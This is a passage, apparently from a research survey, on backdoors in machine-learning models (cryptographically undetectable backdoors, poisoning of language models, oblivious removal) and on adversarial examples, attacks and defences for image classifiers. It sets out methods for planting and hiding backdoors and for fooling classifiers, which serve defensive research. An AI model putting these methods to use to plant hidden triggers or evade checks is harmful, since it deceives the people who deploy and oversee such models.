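Haselhorst and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the suspect model to stay close to the trusted one. The attack could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Other adaptive attacks may do better.

A LessWrong post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that no defence can find a good backdoor unless the defender knows the attacker's aim. Every language model has countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, so a search for arbitrary backdoors would produce many false alarms. The 2026 results show that the claim is too strong for the backdoors researchers have tested. But false alarms are still a problem, since someone has to decide whether an unusual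 response is malicious.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

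Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a step that checks whether the minor details of an application encode a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one. This guarantee covers only a bank that sends inputs and reads the outputs, since anyone who could inspect the classifier might notice the added step.

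The second construction remains undetectable even if the bank can examine every weight and all the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer follows the correct procedure on the correct data, but draws those numbers from a distribution with a pattern hidden along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction changes the network's answer. To distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another simple kind of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph.

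The theorem assumes that the attacker trains the model, rather than being an outsider who plants text on web pages, and its stronger guarantee is for networks much simpler than today's language models. It shows that no test can catch every backdoor, but the backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that spectral methods would probably expose backdoors made by poisoning. Checking the training computation could stop their second attack, but only if the check also covers where the random numbers came from.

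In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on attackers who can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on $m$ such examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with $m$ examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

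In practice, the defender's problem is getting those marked examples, which Kaneko's proof assumes are available. The proof compares how hard planting and reconstruction are once both sides have the data. It does not cover poison that the attacker has optimised for a particular secret, as in *Winter Soldier*, or any tampering with the weights or random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

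A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe methods that make a model safe without testing it for a backdoor, and compare them to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your needing to see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answer is a fixed multiple of the input, in arithmetic that wraps around at some number $n$, as hours do on a clock. To get the answer for an input $x^*$ that an attacker may have chosen, the defender draws a random number $u$ and uses

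$$f(x^*) = f(x^* + u) - f(u).$$

Individually, $u$ and $x^* + u$ are completely random, whatever $x^*$ is. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of all inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is therefore at most 2 per cent. Repeating the calculation with new random values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker could defeat this only by making the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

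Adding a little noise to the input doesn't give the same protection. The 2022 paper found that this defence works only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. Otherwise, the attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around the chosen input. The 2024 method spreads its queries over the whole range of normal inputs, so there is no small area to corrupt.

The method needs an equation that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for data whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also prove that no such method can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody has such an equation for recognising road signs or writing computer code, so the method does not yet protect the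 systems that most need it.

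## How can a tiny change to an image fool a classifier?

Even if nobody has tampered with a network's training, an attacker can search for a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network misclassify a picture.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $C(x)$ be the class that the network gives to picture $x$, and suppose that it correctly gives the class $y$. A picture $x'$ is an adversarial example within the budget $\varepsilon$ if

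$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(x') \ne y.$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class $t$, so the second condition becomes $C(x') = t$. The subscript $p$ sets how to measure the change. With $p = \infty$, its size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4/255 with $p = \infty$ lets every value move by up to four brightness steps.

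The definition assumes that $y$ is still the right answer after the change. For photographs, researchers rely on the small budget to ensure this. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues avoided the assumption in part of their work by using an artificial task in which a formula gives the true class of every input. They could then discard any change that altered the true class.

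### The fast gradient sign method

Let $g = \nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It has one slope for each pixel value. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \approx L(x, y; \theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. To make the sum as large as possible, every $\delta_i$ should have the same sign as $g_i$ and use the whole budget:

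$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

A linear classifier shows why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the network's score for "speed limit" over "stop" is $s = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colours per pixel, the picture has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let $\varepsilon$ be 4/255. If the attacker moves each value in the direction of its weight's sign, every value adds $0.01 \times 4/255 \approx 0.000157$ to the score, and the total is

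$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 23.6.$$

If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.06.$$

In a logistic classifier, an attacker's change that adds 23.6 to the score multiplies the odds of "speed limit" by about 18 billion, while random noise that adds 0.06 raises them by about 6 per cent. Both move every pixel value by exactly four steps. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

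The example is simplified, because real gradients are larger for some pixels than others and change as the picture changes, and a pixel that is already fully bright can't get brighter. But the method worked well on real classifiers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deep network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. These experiments used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. A change that large is easy to see, although people can still read the digits.

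### Taking many steps, and finding the smallest change

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original picture, which becomes less accurate as the picture moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y; \theta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has gone over the budget back to the nearest value allowed.

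A search like this could get stuck at a mediocre solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at very different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same. The researchers therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated inputs with much higher loss that PGD had missed.

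PGD can fool an ordinary network on almost every picture. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 94.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. 100 steps of PGD cut its accuracy to 3.7 per cent at a budget of 3/255 and to 0.7 per cent at 8/255.

An attacker can also look for the smallest change that works, instead of fixing a budget in advance. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013. Ideally, they would have solved

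$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x') = t,$$

but the class changes abruptly, which gives the search no slope to follow. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, they replaced the condition with a loss:

$$\min_{x'}\; c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 + L(x', t; \theta).$$

If $c$ is too large, the picture barely changes and keeps its class. The attack succeeds with a small $c$ but changes the picture more than necessary, so the attacker tries several values and keeps the smallest successful change.

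*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated this attack. The average distortion was 0.089 for 900 pictures of handwritten digits and 0.0107 for 112 ImageNet photographs. This fits the linear calculation, since a larger picture has more values to change, so each can change by less. But the two networks also differed in other ways, so picture size may not explain the whole gap.

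A search of this kind can find a small change that fools the classifier, but it cannot prove that no smaller one exists. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to find changes that were provably the smallest possible. This let them measure a defence without depending on the strength of an attack. For instance, retraining on adversarial examples made the smallest successful change 4.2 times larger.

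### Attacking a model from outside

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker can instead make the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 12 networks to recognise digits and averaged their predictions. The averaged prediction was wrong for 91.1 per cent of examples made to fool the whole group and 87.9 per cent of those made to fool only one member. The networks differed only in their random seeds, which favoured transfer.

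Transfer was weaker between different kinds of model. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that had fooled a deep network and tested them on two other classifiers. A simple linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the network on 54.6 per cent of them, and a classifier that responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns did so on 16 per cent.

An attacker who can send pictures to the model and read the probabilities it returns can estimate the gradient directly. Changing one pixel value at a time, up and then down, would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient of a 224 by 224 picture. It is cheaper to change all the values at once in $m$ random directions $u_j$:

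$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j.$$

Each bracket uses two queries to measure the slope in one direction, and the average points roughly along the true gradient. In 2018, Andrew Ilyas and others used this method for targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The attacks succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries per picture. When the classifier returned only its top answer, without probabilities, the success rate was 90 per cent and the median rose to about 2.7 million queries. A company that monitors its service would have a good chance of noticing that many near-identical pictures.

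### Stickers and printed patches

Someone who attacks a real road sign can't adjust every pixel that the camera records. The camera also sees the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, any of which could spoil a delicate pattern. For physical objects, attackers therefore usually limit the area they change rather than the size of the change, and look for a pattern $\delta$ that works on average over many viewing conditions $T$:

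$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log P_\theta\big(t \mid T(x, \delta)\big)\big].$$

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, designed to make a classifier label it as a speed-limit sign. The attack succeeded in every picture taken under laboratory conditions and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers knew the classifier's internals, and they tested the classifier alone rather than a complete driving system.

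An attacker who uses a patch doesn't even need to know the scene in advance. In a 2017 demonstration by Tom Brown and others, a network identified a banana on a table with 97 per cent confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the network classified the photograph as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence.

Anyone can see these stickers, so they are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense defined above. They are dangerous because people take them for graffiti or decoration and still recognise the object.

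### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and in a nearly linear network many small changes add up, as in the calculation above. When Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks, researchers had suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of error between the training examples.

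Other evidence besides the success of FGSM supported the linear explanation. As a picture moved along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and its answers were wrong over a wide range instead of in small pockets. Linearity could also explain transfer, if different networks all resemble the same linear classifier. Among the examples that both the deep network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

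*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. A picture and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. If the linear explanation were literally true, both pictures would lie in the same region. PGD's advantage over FGSM is also evidence against strict linearity, because one step would be optimal in a linear network.

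These results rule out the strict version, but a path with many slight bends can still climb steadily, so they don't rule out the basic mechanism, in which many small changes all push the same way. That mechanism doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

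$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The shape of a dog's ears might be robust, while a faint texture common in dog photographs might not be. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either, since both reduce the loss.

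To test whether non-robust features predict the class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person, except for those that are right by chance. They changed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by chance.

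A harder version of the experiment answers the possible objection that the small changes carried over a trace of what cats visibly look like. It labelled every dog "cat" and gave every other class one fixed wrong label too. A network that learned from the visible content would label real dogs as cats and score below chance, but the new network reached 43.7 per cent. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026 and got 62.0 per cent on the original and 33.4 per cent on the harder one.

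This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers built the training set to isolate the suspected cause. This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled set were also most easily fooled by examples made on the original network.

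Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues made examples that fooled one network but not four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful, scoring 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones. Small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the right answer for about 86 per cent of the examples, whereas about 95 per cent of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class. Crawford and colleagues call their examples "adversarial bugs", quirks of one set of weights.

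Attacks rely on such quirks less often when the budget is larger. At a budget of 3/255, about 40 per cent of successful PGD examples hardly affected the four other networks. At 8/255, the share was only 0.2 per cent, so with a large enough budget PGD nearly always changes patterns that several networks have learned.

### Overlapping features inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the cause in how a network stores features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, which researchers call superposition. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ in the network's internal activity, and the directions overlap. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and the directions have length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

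$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference, and it stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are present at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that all the interference adds up in the same direction, as with the pixels in the linear example.

Stevinson and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced none. The experiments also reproduced transfer, in which an attack made on one network works on another. Attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time when the training data allowed the networks to arrange their features differently, and 98 per cent of the time when correlations in the data forced them all into nearly the same arrangement.

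The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025) found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

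Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to overlap.

### High dimensions and too little data

Some theorists have argued that adversarial examples arise because images have so many pixel values. A simple model places all possible pictures on the surface of a sphere in $n$ dimensions, with a classifier that is wrong on a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface. When $n$ is large, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the edge of the cap is only about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ of the radius away from it. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072 and this distance is about 4 per cent of the radius. Half of all points are therefore at most that far from an error. Errors covering the same total area in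 any other shape would be that close to at least as many points.

Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. The changes that fool a network also don't fool people looking at the same pictures. Networks that take inputs of the same size can differ widely in robustness, so the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation.

A shortage of training data could explain some of those differences. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and others studied a simple model where each class is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. They proved that robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary accuracy does, and that the number grows at least with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 one. In practice, adding artificially generated pictures does help developers who train for robustness. But more data probably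 wouldn't be enough without such training, because the features that Ilyas and colleagues identified would still predict the label and an ordinary network would still use them.

### How much of the space does a class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, based the geometric argument on the network itself rather than the number of pixels. They considered all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, including those a person wouldn't recognise as anything. They sampled these inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence.

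They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, their main measure is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, this estimate of their dimension is 10. For samples from a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, and another method of estimating dimension gave about 20. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's classes spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs spread over about 20. Nearly all the samples from the standard networks looked like noise.

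Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must be close to everything. Take two random points in a space of $D$ dimensions where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Each coordinate adds 1/6 to their expected squared distance, so for CIFAR-10 the total is $3{,}072/6 = 512$. Now replace one of the points with a region that extends a long way in $d$ directions. The other point can always be matched in those directions, and only the remaining $D - d$ contribute to the distance. If the region is an ellipsoid with typical radius $R$, then

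$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D - d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where the second term allows for the region's limited size. In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one that used all 3,072.

A squared distance of 50 is still well beyond the usual limit on an attack. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, so after taking square roots, the region in this toy model is about four times as far away as the limit allows. The calculation supports the claim that classes with more dimensions are closer, but it doesn't show that a small attack will reach them. In real networks, the measured distances fell almost to zero for the classes with the most dimensions.

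The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0 to more than 70 per cent. In the more robust networks, classes had fewer dimensions and were further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions per class, far more than real photographs have. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

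This correlation doesn't show that fewer dimensions make a network robust, because none of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. Training on adversarial examples, the usual way to make a network robust, could have caused both the robustness and the drop in dimensions by pushing the borders of each class away from the training pictures.

The measurement method may also contribute to the correlation. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost the same noise, so the measured dimension is bound to be high. A high dimension could then be another sign that a network is easy to fool rather than the reason for it. The 90 per cent threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on real test pictures is typically only 60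 to 70 per cent. A more convincing test would be to train networks to use fewer dimensions, without any adversarial examples in the training data, and check whether their robust accuracy rises.

### Robust classifiers and human judgement

Salvatore and colleagues suspect that a network can't become fully robust until its classes more closely resemble human ones. If so, networks that are already fairly robust should classify pictures at least somewhat as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements with those of four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, with robust accuracies from 42.2 to 62.3 per cent.

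For each pair of classifiers, the researchers searched for pictures to which the two confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They made the pictures by adjusting the inputs of an image generator, rather than by altering photographs, so that the results contained object-like shapes. They used only the classifiers' outputs to guide the adjustments. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

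Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed around it, no better than chance. People mostly agreed with each other, and a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other viewers at least 85 per cent of the time. However, the design forces the four classifiers to average 50 per cent, because whenever one of a pair agrees with a person, the other doesn't. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

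Results from 17 other robust classifiers avoid this problem because those classifiers played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people measurably more often.

Robust training keeps a classifier's answer stable within a small distance of real photographs, but the generated pictures could be far outside that range. Reznik and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly teach the classifier where the borders between classes should lie at those distances. They tested only robustness to small changes in every pixel, so classifiers trained to resist other changes might agree with people more often.

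## How robust have image classifiers been made?

The most robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test pictures when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to eight brightness steps. Most of the progress has come from adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many other defences, but according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), all those without a mathematical guarantee had been broken. Many had blocked a particular attack without making the network any harder to fool.

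### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others proposed in 2015, was an early example. It trains two networks in turn, and both divide their raw scores $z$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. After training, the developer sets $T$ back to 1. In the designers' tests on one network, the method cut an attack's success rate from 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent.

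The attack failed largely for a numerical reason. Suppose the temperature $T$ was 100 during training, and the network learned to put the correct class 5 points ahead after its scores were divided by $T$. Before the division, the lead is 500 points. With $T$ back at 1, each wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never moves. The adversarial examples still exist, because changing the temperature doesn't change which score is highest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* broke the defence in 2016 with attacks that computed the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded every time.

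Researchers call this gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network having gradients that don't help find adversarial examples. *REGroup* (2020) lists three ways it can happen. The gradient can be close to zero, as after distillation. It can be missing, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values to a few levels and rounding is flat almost everywhere. Or it can be noisy because the defence randomly crops or resizes the picture before every prediction.

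In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences from one conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, as *MUTEN* (2021) also notes, and the other two used adversarial training. The three researchers broke six of the seven gradient-masking defences completely and the seventh partly. For defences that used rounding, they ran the real defence to get the network's answer but computed the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

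One way to expose masking is to give the attack a budget of 255/255. The attacker can then replace the picture with anything, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballots, and one attack with this unlimited budget still left a network 16 per cent accurate. The attack was failing, so its results at smaller budgets were not reliable evidence of the network's robustness.

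### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers used to choose their own attack settings when testing a defence, and a badly chosen step size or loss could make a weak network look robust. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so very large scores can't make its gradient vanish. The third attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses in a network whose gradients are masked.

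AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of almost every defence its designers tested. It also finds failures that a long run of ordinary PGD misses. One of the ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues compared with people had an accuracy of 46.5 per cent after 100 steps of PGD and 42.2 per cent under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's fixed settings also made results from different papers comparable, which led to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each prediction, because such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

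A network's true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured figure, but not higher. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody can search every allowed change, so a stronger attack may exist. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 how much stronger an attack can be when it is adapted to the defence. The defence they studied gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and collects predictions from several of its layers. For each class, it ranks the layers' scores and keeps the third-highest. The defence seemed promising partly because attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like shapes when the target class was "cat".

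The ranking and the random noise both masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranking with a simple average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 as they added each improvement.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
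| Attack the averaged version instead | 32.6% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

All of these techniques already existed, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that breaking a defence had become mainly a matter of applying known methods carefully. Attacks need checking too. One of the defence's designers found a bug in the first version of their attack, which had produced changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

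### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training looks for weights that work well on the worst pictures an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the developer's. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method for the inner part in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues used PGD in 2017. Each update of the network has three steps:

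1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures and adds a random change within the budget to each.
2. It runs PGD against the network's current weights. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 each, with a budget of 8/255.
3. It keeps the altered pictures fixed, gives them their correct labels, and makes an ordinary SGD update on them.

The weights change with every update, so the program has to make new adversarial examples each time. It doesn't have to calculate how the attack's output would change with the weights, because Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst picture is also the gradient of the inner maximum. In practice this is an approximation, since PGD only finds a picture close to the worst one.

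A linear classifier shows what this training does to the weights. Let $y$ be 1 or $-1$ and let the score be $w \cdot x$. The attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\Big(1 + e^{-(y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|)}\Big).$$

In adversarial training, every weight has a drawback because an attacker can exploit it. Suppose one pixel value is, on average, 10 steps brighter in speed-limit signs than in stop signs. An ordinary classifier uses this difference to tell the signs apart. An attacker who can change each value by 8 steps can reverse the difference, so a classifier trained against that attacker learns to ignore the pixel. It then loses whatever accuracy the pixel provided on unaltered pictures.

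Developers can adjust this trade-off. A popular method called TRADES trains on unaltered pictures and adds a penalty if the network's probabilities change under attack:

$$L(x,y;\theta) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big).$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness, but raising it further may not make the model more robust. In experiments by Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) from 95.2 to 93.1 per cent, while robust accuracy stayed close to 71 per cent.

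Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every attack step runs the network forwards and backwards. With ten steps, each update takes about nine times as much, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation by training first on small pictures with a one-step attack, and then briefly on full-sized pictures with a three-step attack. They estimated that using full-sized pictures and the three-step attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

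### The best results so far

All the results below are against AutoAttack. The two leaderboard entries were each the most robust on RobustBench's list for their dataset and perturbation budget when Bunzel analysed them in July 2026 for *VanillaBench* (2026). Both use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network.

| Network | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
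|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Leaderboard's best, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Leaderboard's best, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. Some later papers test new methods on much smaller networks, so their results are hard to compare with those on the leaderboard. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for example, reports 82.6 per cent clean and 51.0 per cent robust accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

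Much of the recent improvement came from extra training images. CIFAR-10 is small, so developers add millions of generated images. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original images alone, its accuracy was 77.2 per cent on clean images and 56.9 per cent under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original, the figures rose to 94.4 and 73.8 per cent.

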